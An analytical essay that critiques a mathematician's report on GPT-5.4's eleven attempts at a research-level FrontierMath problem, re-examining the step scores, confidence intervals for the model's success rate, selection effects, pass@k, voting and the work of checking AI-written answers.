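Naskręcki marks each of his seven steps as fully found, partly found or not found. The table gives his marks, the score he reports for each run, the score that follows from his stated rule, and the kind of answer the model submitted.

| Run | S1 | S2 | S3 | S4 | S5 | S6 | S7 | Printed score | Score by the stated rule | Submission |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
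| Iter 1 | part | part | part | – | – | – | – | 1 | 1.5 | guess |
| Iter 2 | part | part | – | – | – | – | – | 0.5 | 1 | zero |
| Iter 3 | part | full | part | part | – | part | part | 2.5 | 3.5 | zero |
| Iter 4 | full | full | part | part | part | part | – | 3 | 4 | program |
| Iter 5 | full | full | part | part | part | part | – | 3 | 4 | program |
| Iter 6 | part | full | part | part | part | part | – | 2.5 | 3.5 | program |
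| Iter 7 | full | full | part | part | part | full | – | 4 | 4.5 | program |
| Iter 8 | part | part | – | – | – | – | – | 0.5 | 1 | guess |
| Iter 9 | full | full | part | full | part | full | – | 4.5 | 5 | program |
| Iter 10 | part | part | – | – | – | – | – | 0.5 | 1 | guess |
| Final | full | full | full | full | full | full | full | 7 | 7 | program (correct) |

The stated rule gives one point for a step found in full and half a point for one found in part. By that rule, the printed scores of all ten failures are too low. Iter 4, for instance, has two full steps and four partial ones, so it should score 4, but its printed score is 3. The average for the ten failures should be 2.9 instead of 2.2.

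Every printed score fits a different rule, in which a partial step earns a quarter of a point and the total is rounded up to the next half point, so these are probably not ten separate arithmetic errors. Perhaps Naskręcki or Claude Code changed the rule at some stage and forgot to update the description. The runs come out in the same order under either rule.

GPT-5.4 found at least part of both S1 and S2 in all eleven runs. Each time it recognised an algebraic structure and computed a key quantity, then tested small cases by brute force, then worked out how two natural ways of counting the solutions were related. Naskręcki concludes that these first steps are well within what the model can do reliably. That seems fair for the steps themselves, but the model completed S1 in only five runs and S2 in seven.

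The runs differ much more from S3 onwards. S3 is recognising that the objects belong to a special class. The model got at least part of it in eight runs, but all of it only in the correct one. It completed S6, the classification of the subsets that satisfy the conditions, in three runs, so the later steps were not always harder. One of those runs was Iter 7, where S3, S4 and S5 were all incomplete. A full mark therefore seems to mean that the model had found the idea behind a step, even if it was missing something the step depends on, which could make the final number wrong.

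Naskręcki calls the bottleneck S7, which uses symmetry to simplify the last calculation. The model missed this step entirely in nine of the failed runs and found part of it in the other, Iter 3. But every failed run also left S3 and S5 incomplete, so a hint about S7 alone would not have filled all the gaps in any of them.

In a post on X that Garry's List reproduces, Naskręcki wrote that only one run reached "a critical conclusion that enabled the entire solution". He did not identify the conclusion, but his table is consistent with his account. If S3, S5 and S7 were unrelated, and the model had a one in eleven chance of completing each, it would complete all three in only about one run in 1,331. More likely, one discovery made the others easier. Whoever assigned the marks knew which run had the right answer, though, and may have marked it more generously.

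Together, the ten failed attempts contain four complete steps of the solution (S1, S2, S4 and S6) and parts of the other three. Combining them would have given someone a good start on the problem, but not a solution. Naskręcki writes in the summary at the top of the report that the eleven attempts collectively cover most of the solution, which is true but not very informative, because one of the eleven covers all of it.

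### The ten wrong answers

In five of the failed attempts (Iters 4, 5, 6, 7 and 9), GPT-5.4 submitted an algorithm to calculate the answer. In three (Iters 1, 8 and 10) it submitted a number it had estimated, and in Iters 2 and 3 it submitted zero.

Naskręcki does not report what the five failed programs returned. They may have produced wrong integers or run past the 30-second limit, which also counts as a wrong answer. The model did not find S7, which simplifies the calculation, in any of these five runs, so the programs could have been too slow. It also had only part of S3 and S5 in each run, so the mathematics was probably faulty too.

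The three guesses were 6.8%, 6.5% and 6.4% too high. The model calculated the sum for small cases, looked at how the results grew, and extrapolated to the full-sized problem. If the errors had been random, the guesses would have been further apart, and some would probably have been too low. The model had no memory of its other runs, so it very likely made the same mistake three times. Naskręcki suspects that it overestimated how many cases satisfied the problem's conditions. Averaging the guesses would not have helped, since the average is still 6.6% too high.

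In Iter 8, one of the three runs that ended in a guess, the model seems to have settled for a guess while it still had enough tokens to continue. Its transcript is the shortest of the ten failures, at 1,909 lines compared with 3,235 for the longest, though lines are only a rough measure of tokens.

The two zeros came from the same conceptual error. According to Naskręcki, the model found that one part of the answer was zero and wrongly took this to mean that no cases satisfied the conditions, which would leave nothing to add up.

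A simpler problem shows the mistake. Twelve points with whole-number coordinates lie on the circle x² + y² = 25, among them (3, 4) and (−3, 4). The sum of x + x² over all twelve is 150, because the x terms cancel in positive and negative pairs and the x² terms add up to 150. A careless solver might see that the x terms add up to zero, conclude that there are no such points, and answer zero.

An error like this can be hard to see in a long solution. *Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics* (2026) makes the general point that an argument can be unsound even if every step after one wrong claim follows correctly from the step before. Here, if no cases satisfied the conditions, zero would be the right answer.

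Iter 3 is the only failed attempt in which the model found any part of S7, the step about cancellation. The model may have correctly seen that a large part of the sum cancels and then wrongly concluded that the whole sum does. This is a guess, and it would not explain Iter 2, where the model made the same error without finding any part of S7.

### The last-mile problem

Naskręcki calls the eleven runs "a striking illustration of the last-mile problem in AI mathematical reasoning". In delivery, the last mile is the stretch from a local depot to the customer's door, which is often the most difficult and expensive part. He means that GPT-5.4 can find many of the right ideas but usually fails to combine them into a complete, correct calculation.

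Researchers have seen something similar on easier problems. Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Hard2Verify*, had experts mark every step of 200 solutions that three AI models wrote for recent competition problems. One of the models, Claude Sonnet 4, got more than half of its steps right, but only four of its 72 solutions were entirely right. All three models tended to start well and go wrong after a few steps.

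Arithmetic explains part of this. If a solution has seven steps and a model has an 80% chance of getting each one right, it will get all seven right only about 21% of the time. Its work would look impressive when judged step by step, even though most of its final answers would be wrong.

The phrase "last mile" overstates how close most of GPT-5.4's failed attempts came to success. It fits Iter 9 best, but even there the model had gaps in S3 and S5, well before the end. Naskręcki writes that the model found "substantial fragments" of the solution in every run, but in Iters 2, 8 and 10 it had only parts of the first two steps.

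He suggests giving the model tools for checking its work, such as "code execution with feedback", but GPT-5.4's Python tool already provided that. More computing time might have helped, since he reports that the model could not run its code for the full-sized problem. He also suggests giving the model access to earlier successful attempts, which could help on related problems but would give away the solution to this one.

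### How far to trust the report

The report's byline names Naskręcki and includes the note "co-generated with Claude Code", a product of Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main competitors. That is no reason to dismiss the report, but AI programs make mistakes when assessing mathematics. Luong and colleagues built an AI grader for Olympiad proofs and found it a reasonable but still imperfect stand-in for human experts. Pandit and colleagues tested 29 AI checkers on individual steps. The best, GPT-5, averaged about 87% accuracy across correct and incorrect steps, while weak checkers accepted nearly everything. These were models from 2025, and Claude Code was probably running a better one in March 2026.

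Human marks would have been uncertain too. When Schmitt and colleagues had several people grade the same AI solutions, the graders agreed about 90% of the time on overall progress, but less often on narrower questions, such as whether a solution contained a key insight. Choosing between "full" and "part" is a similarly narrow judgement, so a half-point difference between two runs means very little.

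The averages in the report have problems beyond the scoring rule. Naskręcki's mean of 3.4 for the six runs with a submitted program leaves out the correct run, and his mean of 0.6 for the other five leaves out Iter 3. The next table gives the means with these runs included, first using his printed scores and then using the scores that follow from his rule.

| Average score | As printed | Printed scores, all runs included | Stated rule, all runs included |
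|---|---|---|---|
| Ten failures | 2.2 | 2.2 | 2.9 |
| All eleven runs | 2.68 | 2.64 | 3.27 |
| Six runs with a program | 3.4 | 4.0 | 4.7 |
| Five runs without one | 0.6 | 1.0 | 1.6 |
| Ratio of the last two averages | 5.7 | 4.0 | 2.9 |

Naskręcki may have had a reason to leave out Iter 3. In one place, he compares runs in which the model spent at least 30% of its tokens on developing an algorithm with runs in which it spent none, and Iter 3 presumably fell in between. But elsewhere he wrongly presents 0.6 as the average for all runs without a program.

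The difference between the two groups is real but smaller than he reports. Among the failures alone, the runs with a program average 4.2 and the others 1.6. No failure with a program scored lower than any failure without one. If the five programs had been spread at random among the ten failures, the chance of such a clean split would have been 1 in 126.

#### Does writing code make the model more rigorous?

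Naskręcki thinks that writing code, even incorrect code, "appears to force more rigorous structural reasoning". This is plausible because, to write a counting program, the model has to specify exactly what it is counting, and it can then test the program on small cases.

But the cause could easily run the other way, with the formula giving the model something to program. S5 is the formula for the count, and the model found at least part of it in exactly the six runs where it submitted a program. Without a formula, it could do little more than guess. In Iter 3 it had parts of S3, S4, S6 and S7, which shows serious thought about the problem's structure, but it had no formula and submitted no program.

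The model also wrote code to test small cases in all eleven runs, but the effort it put into an algorithm for the full problem varied. Naskręcki estimates the share of tokens spent on each kind of work, but not the order in which the model did it. The transcripts might show whether the main ideas came before or after the algorithm. A better test would be to tell the model to start on a program early in a randomly chosen half of a new set of runs, then compare the results.

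#### Does depth beat breadth?

Naskręcki also concludes that the model did better when it pursued two or three strategies in depth than when it tried many superficially. He distinguishes five strategies: using tools from analytic number theory, breaking the object into simpler components, reasoning about the dimensions of the parameter space, extrapolating from small cases, and classifying the auxiliary objects to see which qualify.

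His own table of strategies contradicts him, because the model tried fewer strategies in the runs he calls broad than in those he calls deep. The model averaged 1.7 strategies (he prints 1.3) in the broad runs, Iters 2, 8 and 10, and 2.8 in the deep runs, Iters 4, 5, 7 and 9. The table also lists only two strategies for Iter 7, although he writes that the model used at least three in each of Iters 4, 7 and 9.

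If anything, the failed attempts that tried more strategies scored higher. By the stated rule, those with three strategies averaged 4.3 points, those with two averaged 2.5, and the only one with a single strategy scored 1. This does not prove that trying more strategies helps, since a run that is going well may open up more things to try.

Naskręcki may still be right that depth matters, because the number of strategies does not measure how thoroughly the model pursued each one. But his scores cannot settle the question, because they count the steps of the solution the model found and so already measure depth.

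## What one success in eleven says about the chance of success

GPT-5.4 gave the right answer in one of eleven runs, an observed share of 9.1%. The success rate, p, is the chance that any single run gives the right answer, and nobody can observe it directly. If Epoch AI ran the model on Naskręcki's problem many thousands of times, the share of correct runs would be close to p. After only eleven runs, the observed share can be far from p.

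### The binomial model

Eleven runs of a model are like eleven tosses of a biased coin that lands heads with probability p. The binomial model describes such a series under four assumptions. Someone fixes the number of runs in advance, each run either succeeds or fails, p is the same every time, and no run influences another. The chance of exactly k successes in eleven runs is then

C(11, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)¹¹⁻ᵏ

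where C(11, k) is the number of ways to choose which k runs succeed. For a single success, this becomes 11p(1 − p)¹⁰, because one run has to succeed, ten have to fail, and the success can come in any of eleven positions.

The assumptions fit this case well. Scoring is all-or-nothing, Naskręcki reports independent runs under identical conditions, and Epoch seems to have fixed the number of runs in advance. The calculation would be different if Epoch had stopped at the first success.

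The similar wrong answers, such as the two zeros, don't contradict this. A mistake the model tends to make can turn up in separate runs without one run affecting another, just as a loaded die shows too many sixes even though no throw affects the next. That tendency is one reason p is low.

The rate p applies only to this problem, with this model and this setup. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes a model's accuracy on a fixed set of questions from its accuracy on the wider set of similar questions. The eleven runs are evidence only about the first. Another eleven would improve the estimate of p but wouldn't show how well GPT-5.4 does on other problems in arithmetic geometry.

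### The range of plausible rates

The chance that all eleven runs fail is (1 − p)¹¹, so the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)¹¹. The table gives the chances of at least one success and of exactly one success for several values of p.

| Success rate p | At least one success in eleven runs | Exactly one success |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 2.2% | 2.2% |
| 1% | 10.5% | 9.9% |
| 5% | 43% | 33% |
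| 9.1% | 65% | 39% |
| 20% | 91% | 24% |
| 40% | 99.6% | 2.7% |

The natural first estimate of the chance of success per attempt is the observed share, 9.1%, because that value makes exactly one success in eleven most likely. But one success would also be unsurprising if the chance were 5% or 20%, and even at 1% it would happen about one time in ten.

The exact 95% confidence interval (Clopper-Pearson) for the success rate p runs from 0.23% to 41%. It leaves out rates at which the result would have been too surprising. The lower limit is the rate at which eleven runs would produce any success only 2.5% of the time, found by solving 1 − (1 − p)¹¹ = 0.025. The upper limit is the rate at which eleven runs would produce one success or none only 2.5% of the time, found by solving (1 − p)¹¹ + 11p(1 − p)¹⁰ = 0.025.

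The interval therefore runs from about 0.2% to 41%. At the lower end, GPT-5.4 would need more than 400 runs on average for each correct answer, and at the upper end fewer than three.

The interval is so wide because the estimate depends on a single run. If the correct run had failed, the share would have been zero and the interval 0 to 28%. If one more run had succeeded, the share would have been 18% and the interval 2% to 52%. With eleven runs, each success changes the share by nine percentage points, and chance can easily change the number of successes by one or two.

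The error bars that AI researchers most often use would be misleading here. They come from the central limit theorem, under which averages of large samples follow a bell curve. For one success in eleven, they would run from −8% to 26%. A negative success rate is impossible, and the upper limit is much too low.

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested such methods on simulated results with a known true rate. Even with 100 data points, the usual 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. They name FrontierMath, which then had roughly 300 problems, as one of the small, specialised benchmarks that need better methods.

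Some statisticians consider the exact interval too cautious and recommend two alternatives. For GPT-5.4's result, the Wilson interval, an approximation from 1927, is 1.6% to 38%. A Bayesian calculation gives 2.1% to 38%, but it assumes that every success rate from 0 to 100% was equally likely beforehand. That assumption is generous, since no earlier model had solved the problem. The intervals differ mostly at the lower end, where the data are weakest.

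In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) warns against using another popular method, the bootstrap, for evaluations with fewer than 100 items. The bootstrap estimates uncertainty by drawing new samples at random from the observed results. With one success in eleven, the standard version gives an interval of 0 to 27%, because it can only draw from the one success and ten failures already observed. Arawjo's software reports no statistics for fewer than 15 data points, so by that standard eleven runs are too few for any interval.

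### How many more runs would help

The next table shows how the exact interval would narrow if one run in eleven kept succeeding.

| Total runs | Correct runs | 95% interval for p |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 1 | 0.2% to 41% |
| 44 | 4 | 2.5% to 22% |
| 110 | 10 | 4.4% to 16% |
| 1,100 | 100 | 7.5% to 11% |

Four times as many runs make the interval about half as wide. Another 99 runs, for 110 in total, would be enough for most purposes, because they would distinguish a model that succeeds once in fifty runs from one that succeeds once in five. Another eleven runs would be much less informative. Even if p is exactly 9.1%, all eleven would fail 35% of the time, so that result would not show that the first success was a fluke.

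About a hundred runs per problem is feasible. For *Riemann-Bench*, Garre, Knutsen and colleagues (2026) ran seven models 100 times on each of 25 research-level problems, or 17,500 runs, so that their results would not depend on a few or selected attempts. One success in 100 runs would put the upper limit for p at 5.4%, compared with 41% for one in eleven. Naskręcki estimates that each run uses 100,000 or more reasoning tokens, so 99 more runs on his problem would take roughly ten million tokens or more.

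Epoch AI has done something similar on the easier tiers of FrontierMath. In October 2025, after 32 runs of GPT-5, it picked ten problems at random from those no model had solved and ran GPT-5 another 100 times on each. None of these additional runs gave a correct answer. For each problem, 100 failures in 100 runs put the upper limit for p at 3.6%.

If p is well below 9%, even 110 runs are not many. At a rate of 1%, they would produce about one success on average, and the estimate would again rest on a single run. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) points out that with n samples per problem, a success rate below 1/n will probably look like zero. The researchers drew at least 16,384 samples per problem, then continued until they had ten successes or had reached 32,768 samples. This was feasible because they used school and competition problems. On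 Naskręcki's problem, getting ten successes would take around 110 runs if p is 9.1%, but around 1,000 if it is 1%.

### Why the observed share probably overstates p

Naskręcki's problem became known because a run succeeded, but the calculation so far has treated it as if someone had chosen it before the test. GPT-5.4 was also attempting many other unsolved problems, and if it had solved one of those instead, that problem's author would have been in the news.

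In March 2026, Epoch AI reported that models had solved 20 of the 48 private Tier 4 problems at least once. Two of the 20 were newly solved, so 30 had been unsolved before GPT-5.4, including Naskręcki's. Epoch ran GPT-5.4 (xhigh) on all of Tier 4, so the other 29 presumably got eleven runs each as well.

Suppose p were 1% for each of the 30 problems. The chance of at least one success in eleven runs would be 10.5% per problem, so the model would solve about three of the 30. Nearly all of those would have exactly one correct run in eleven, or 9.1%, which is about nine times the true rate. The other 27 or so would have no correct runs, and few people would hear about them.

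If a problem attracts attention because at least one of eleven attempts succeeded, its observed success rate is at least one in eleven, however small the true rate p is. The observed rate for such problems averages p / (1 − (1 − p)¹¹). This is 9.6% when the true rate is 1% and 22% when the true rate is 20%, so the exaggeration is serious only when success is rare.

Statisticians call this effect the winner's curse. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, measured it in AI leaderboards, where the top-scoring model has usually been lucky as well as able. They compared 173 models on SWE-bench Verified, a test of 500 software tasks, and estimated that the leaders' score of 79.2% was 0.9 percentage points too high. Across 14 benchmarks, the excess ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points. In the example with 30 problems, the excess is more than eight points, mainly because each share comes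 from only eleven runs. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (2026) found the same upward bias when evaluators try several configurations of an AI system and report the best score.

#### What happened on the other problems

The example predicts about three solved problems, but Epoch credits GPT-5.4 (xhigh) with solving only one of the 30, Naskręcki's. The difference could easily be chance, since the model would solve one or none about 16% of the time if its success rate were 1% on every problem. But 1% could also be too high for the group as a whole.

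The 30 problems received about 330 runs, with one reported success. If p was the same for every problem, the best estimate is one in 330, or 0.3%. At the other extreme, p could be 9.1% for Naskręcki's problem and zero for the other 29. The probability of exactly one success in 330 runs is 37% in the first case and 39% in the second, so the results fit both cases about equally well.

The truth probably lies somewhere in between, because success rates usually vary a lot from problem to problem. In *Benchmarks in Leipzig*, Stump, Calvo Cortes and colleagues (2026) had three models attempt 100 research-level questions 20 times each. Claude Opus 4.7 solved 44 questions at least once, 20 of them in only one to four runs. GPT-5.5 solved 75 at least once, 12 of them in only one to four runs and 47 in at least 15. It is therefore not unusual for a model to solve a problem only occasionally, or to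 fail in all 20 tries.

Earlier failures are another reason to suspect a low rate. *More Bang for the Buck*, a 2026 paper on using a fixed computing budget well, gives (1 − p)ⁿ as the fraction of problems with success rate p that remain unsolved after n rounds. After ten rounds, 90% of the problems with a rate of 1% are still unsolved, compared with 11% of those with a rate of 20%. The remaining problems are therefore increasingly those with low success rates.

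The formula does not apply exactly to Naskręcki's problem, because most of the earlier failures came from weaker models. But models tend to solve the same problems. In October 2025, Epoch AI sorted its runs on Tiers 1 to 3 into six groups, mostly by model, and found that runs from at least two groups had solved 140 of the 165 solved problems. A problem that every earlier model failed was therefore probably hard for GPT-5.4 too.

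Errors in the benchmark weaken the comparison with the other 29 problems. If all 19 Tier 4 problems that Epoch AI later corrected or removed were among the 30 unsolved ones, only 11 sound problems would remain. With a 1% chance of success per attempt, GPT-5.4 would be expected to solve about one of them, as it did, so selection could explain the result even in this extreme case.

#### Correcting for the selection

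The interval can account for the selection. Suppose that only problems with at least one correct run come to public notice. Among those, the chance of seeing exactly one correct run in eleven is 95% if p, the chance of success on each run, is 1%. It is 59% if p is 9.1%, 26% if p is 20% and 2.7% if p is 40%, and it approaches 100% as p approaches zero.

Such a problem must therefore have at least one success, so seeing exactly one gives no reason to reject even a tiny success rate. Accounting for this lowers the interval's lower limit from 0.2% to zero but barely changes the upper limit, from 41% to 40%. The ordinary interval can fail badly here. If p were 0.1%, GPT-5.4 would rarely solve the problem in eleven runs, but whenever it did, the ordinary interval would start at 0.23% or higher and miss the true rate.

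This correction is rather strict, because it ignores everything known about the other problems and about how the model reached its answer. Collecting new data would be a better remedy. To check their method, Xu and colleagues picked the leading model on half of a benchmark's tasks and scored it on the other half, so that luck in the first half could not inflate the score. For Naskręcki's problem, this would mean estimating p from new runs alone, without the original eleven. If 99 new runs all failed, the upper limit on p would be 3.7%. If nine of the 99 succeeded, the original estimate of 9.1% would look like a good one.

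### What the one success does establish

Selection cannot produce a correct answer from a model that is unable to find one. If p were zero, GPT-5.4 would fail however many times it ran. So p is above zero for this model and setup, provided that GPT-5.4 neither guessed the answer nor got it from a leak. No one could conclude this about the 29 other problems, although repeated failures do not prove that a rate is zero.

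Epoch AI illustrates this with a ten-step problem in which a model gets each step right half the time. The model would solve it about once in 1,024 runs and would need 709 runs for an even chance of at least one success. Eleven runs would almost certainly all fail, making the problem look impossible.

The eleven runs also rule out a high success rate. If GPT-5.4 had a 50% chance of solving Naskręcki's problem on each attempt, it would succeed at most once in eleven attempts only about one time in 170. Selection does not weaken this conclusion, because it favours problems on which the model did well.

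## Solving a problem once and solving it reliably

GPT-5.4's success rate on Naskręcki's problem could plausibly be anywhere from well under 1% to about 40%. If it is exactly one in eleven, a single run will probably give a wrong answer, while fifty runs will almost certainly include at least one right answer, which the user then has to identify.

### Three measures of success

The simplest measure, pass@1, is the success rate p for a single run. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds, which is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. The strictest measure is the chance that all k runs succeed, which is pᵏ.

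As k grows, the chance of at least one success in k runs rises, while the chance that all k runs succeed falls. At a success rate of one in eleven, two runs have a 17% chance of producing at least one right answer but only a 0.8% chance of both being right. A 90% chance of at least one success in ten runs requires a success rate p of about 21% per run, while a 90% chance of ten successes in ten runs requires about 99%.

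Researchers usually estimate pass@k from a larger batch of runs. The programming benchmark HumanEval introduced both the measure and the standard estimator, according to *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025). If c of n runs succeeded, the estimate is

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k runs out of n, and C(n − c, k) is the number of ways to pick only failures. With one success in eleven runs, the fraction is C(10, k) / C(11, k) = (11 − k)/11, so the estimate of pass@k is k/11. This is the chance that k transcripts drawn at random from the eleven include the correct one.

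| Runs (k) | Pass@k estimated from the eleven runs | Pass@k if p is exactly 1/11 | All k succeed if p is exactly 1/11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.1% | 9.1% | 9.1% |
| 2 | 18% | 17% | 0.8% |
| 3 | 27% | 25% | 0.08% |
| 5 | 45% | 38% | 0.0006% |
| 10 | 91% | 61% | practically zero |

The two pass@k columns diverge because the estimator is designed to be right on average over many repetitions of the whole experiment, but it can be far off in any single one, especially when k is close to n. At k = 11 it gives 100% simply because one of the eleven runs succeeded, though eleven new runs could easily all fail.

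### Choosing among the eleven answers

Under pass@k, a model gets credit if any of its k attempts is correct. Scoring therefore requires someone to know the right answer, as *FUSE* (2026), a paper on combining AI checkers, states explicitly. *Reasoning with Continuous Latent Diffusion* (2026) calls the measure "oracle pass@k". Epoch AI can act as the oracle because it has Naskręcki's reference answer, but a mathematician using GPT-5.4 on a new problem would have no reference answer.

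*Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025) calls this difference the generation-verification gap, which is pass@k minus the share of questions on which the user's selection method picks a right answer. The gap is zero only if the method picks a right answer whenever there is one. These eleven outputs include a right answer, and a random pick finds it 9% of the time, so the gap with random picking is 91 percentage points.

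#### Taking a vote

A user could take the answer that turns up most often, as many AI systems do. Researchers call this majority voting, although the chosen answer only needs more votes than any other.

The vote cannot select the correct integer here, because GPT-5.4 submitted it once and zero twice. Zero wins unless some of the five wrong programs returned the same output. Two matching outputs would tie with zero, and three would beat it.

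This is typical of problems that a model usually gets wrong. *Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data* (2026) compares voting with a trained checker on number puzzles and school word problems. When most of the sampled answers were right, voting produced a right answer more than 99% of the time in both tests. When right answers were a minority, it could do no better than a random pick. Voting therefore helps when a model is already fairly reliable, and in those cases the checker added little or nothing.

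A rare correct answer can still win a vote if each wrong answer is rarer. *Two Calls, Two Moments, and the Vote-Accuracy Curve of Repeated LLM Inference* (2026) notes that the success of a vote also depends on how the wrong answers split. When the answer is a huge integer, there are countless ways to be wrong, so a correct answer that appears in only 9% of runs might well come first. It didn't here, because two runs made the same mistake and answered zero. With a hundred runs the vote might go the other way, because two zeros and one correct answer are too few to show which is more common.

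But more runs do not always make voting more accurate. In *When Many Answers Are Valid, Voting Fails* (2026), researchers sampled up to 32 answers to each of 126 problems about cause and effect. For two trained versions of their model, voting stopped improving after 16 answers, while selection by a program that checked each answer kept improving. Some of those problems have several valid answers, so the correct vote can be split among them, which cannot happen with Naskręcki's problem.

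GPT-5.4's three numerical guesses lie within 0.4% of one another, but all three are more than 6% too high. A user who was suspicious of the answer zero and looked instead for answers that nearly agree could mistake this closeness for independent confirmation.

#### Listening to the model's doubts

Naskręcki reports that GPT-5.4 expressed serious doubt in all eleven runs. In the transcript of the correct one, it called its answer "our best guess" and added "I'm not fully confident."

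He gives four reasons for the doubt. The model could not run its code on the full-sized problem. It had taken many steps, each of which could contain a mistake. Its reasoning became more compressed as it ran low on tokens. Its small test cases sometimes gave odd results, which lowered its confidence in the whole approach. All four are good reasons for doubt, whether or not the solution is correct.

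Naskręcki's conclusion that the model's "self-calibration is poor" is slightly too harsh. A forecaster is well calibrated if events they call 70% likely happen about 70% of the time, so a model that is wrong in ten runs out of eleven should express low confidence. But GPT-5.4 expressed no more confidence when it was right. If it had put its chances at 9% every time, it would have been almost perfectly calibrated, and its user still couldn't have told which answer to choose. Its doubt was useful only as a warning not to rely on any of the eleven answers.

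#### Keeping only the programs

The best simple rule for choosing among the eleven answers is to discard the zeros and the numerical guesses and keep the six programs. One of the six is correct, so a random pick from them succeeds 17% of the time. The rule is reasonable even without knowing which answer is correct, since a program at least contains a method and the guesses were extrapolations. But with only one correct run, it is impossible to know how well the rule would work on another eleven attempts.

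The user could then test the programs on small versions of the problem, where a computer can count every case by brute force, as GPT-5.4 did in all its runs. If a program can handle these versions but gets a total wrong, the user can discard it without understanding the theory. This might eliminate several of the five wrong programs, but it might eliminate none, because the model could have used the same small cases to build them, and a formula that is right for small cases can still be wrong for large ones.

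#### How good a checker has to be

Any such test makes two kinds of mistake, and *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) gives a way to work out their effect. Let τ be the chance that a checker accepts a right answer and f the chance that it accepts a wrong one. If a user keeps running the model until the checker accepts something, the chance that the accepted answer is right is

τp / (τp + f(1 − p))

Suppose a checker accepts 90% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones. If one answer in eleven is right, an accepted answer would be right only 47% of the time, because wrong answers outnumber right ones ten to one. If one answer in a hundred is right, that falls to 8%. For accepted answers to be right 90% of the time at one in eleven, the checker could accept only 1% of wrong answers while still accepting 90% of right ones.

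Extra runs cannot raise this ceiling, and asking the checker again may not help much either. The paper points out that repeated checks are not independent, because a judge that accepts a wrong answer once will probably accept it again, and other judges probably will too. Ten approvals of the same answer are therefore much weaker evidence than they seem.

### What repeated runs have shown elsewhere

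Epoch AI ran GPT-5.4 (xhigh) ten more times on Tier 4, and its pass@10 score was 38%, or 18 of the 48 private problems. GPT-5.4 Pro also scored 38%, and it solved nearly the same set of problems. Since models had solved only 20 Tier 4 problems in total, both versions must have solved at least 16 of the same problems.

The scores are equal, but the Pro score is more useful. The xhigh version got ten tries at each problem, and Epoch used the answer key to find the successes. The Pro score appears to come from a single pass, so a user without a key could expect about the same rate on similar problems. *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* (Howlett, 2026) describes the later ChatGPT-5.5 Pro as several models working together, and explains that companies use additional models to check the first one's work. If GPT-5.4 Pro worked the same way, it did some of the selection before anyone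 saw an answer, and part of its higher price may pay for that.

A smaller comparison from 2025 gives all three measures. Epoch AI ran GPT-5 Pro on Tier 4 twice, once by hand in the ChatGPT app and once in Epoch's usual scaffold. The model solved six problems in each run and eight different problems in total, so it must have solved four of them both times.

| GPT-5 Pro on Tier 4 | Problems solved | Share of 48 |
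|---|---|---|
| In one run | 6 | 13% |
| In at least one of two runs | 8 | 17% |
| In both runs | 4 | 8% |

The conditions differed because the model could search the web in the app. It still repeated four of its six successes, including one on a problem that no other model had solved. This shows that being the first model to solve a problem does not have to be a rare stroke of luck.

Epoch AI's larger study, from October 2025, covers the easier Tiers 1 to 3. Epoch ran GPT-5 on each of 290 problems 32 times. Because of a software bug, the runs used the medium reasoning setting.

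| Runs per problem | Solved at least once | Share of 290 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85 | 29% |
| 2 | 101 | 35% |
| 4 | 114 | 39% |
| 8 | 123 | 43% |
| 16 | 130 | 45% |
| 32 | 134 | 46% |

GPT-5 tended to solve the same problems each time. Two runs solved 85 problems each but only 101 different ones in total, so both runs solved around 69 of them. When GPT-5 solved a problem once, it solved it again on the next try about four times in five. Extra runs therefore added far fewer new problems than they would have if GPT-5 had a 29% chance on every problem. In that case, two runs would solve about half of them and 32 runs practically all.

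If GPT-5.4's success rate on Naskręcki's problem is near 9%, the problem is therefore unusual among solved FrontierMath problems. Most successes in Epoch's study were repeatable. A minority of problems were solved only after many tries, and those account for the slow rise from 29% to 46%.

The gain from doubling the number of runs also shrank, from 5.4 percentage points between one run and two to 1.5 between 16 and 32. Epoch guessed that GPT-5 would never get past 50%, however often it ran. The hundred further runs on each of ten unsolved problems all failed, which fits that guess. Repeated runs help only when the success rate is low but not negligible.

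Epoch recommended the single-run score of 29% as "the number to consider" for anyone who wants to use a model on problems like these. It treated the higher figures as a sign of what models might soon solve reliably.

### The cost of checking without an answer key

When a problem has no numerical answer to check, someone has to read the AI's reasoning and judge whether it is correct. First Proof, run by four mathematicians, shows how much work that takes.

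In the first round, in February 2026, the organisers released ten problems, let anyone try them for a week and did not grade the results. OpenAI ran an unreleased model on all ten. It explains in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that for some problems it submitted the best of a few attempts, chosen by human judgement. Even with its own mathematicians, OpenAI at first thought that a wrong proof, for problem 2, was probably correct. It changed its mind within a week, after reading the organisers' commentary and other people's analysis.

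Other companies' models had the same problem. Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* quotes an estimate that the models in that round solved perhaps eight problems between them and also produced "thousands and thousands of pages of garbage". Some of the wrong proofs were written with great confidence but had a crucial mistake deep in a tedious calculation. GPT-5.4's output on Naskręcki's problem, by contrast, expressed doubt.

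For the second round, in June, the organisers ran the AI systems themselves. Abouzaid and colleagues then brought their 30 referees together at Harvard for two days to grade the 39 solutions. If all 30 worked both days, each solution took about a day and a half of expert time. This was faster than ordinary refereeing, which takes half a year or more for a typical proof, according to Howlett. Lauren Williams, one of the organisers, told him that grading an AI solution is "kind of a painful, thankless task".

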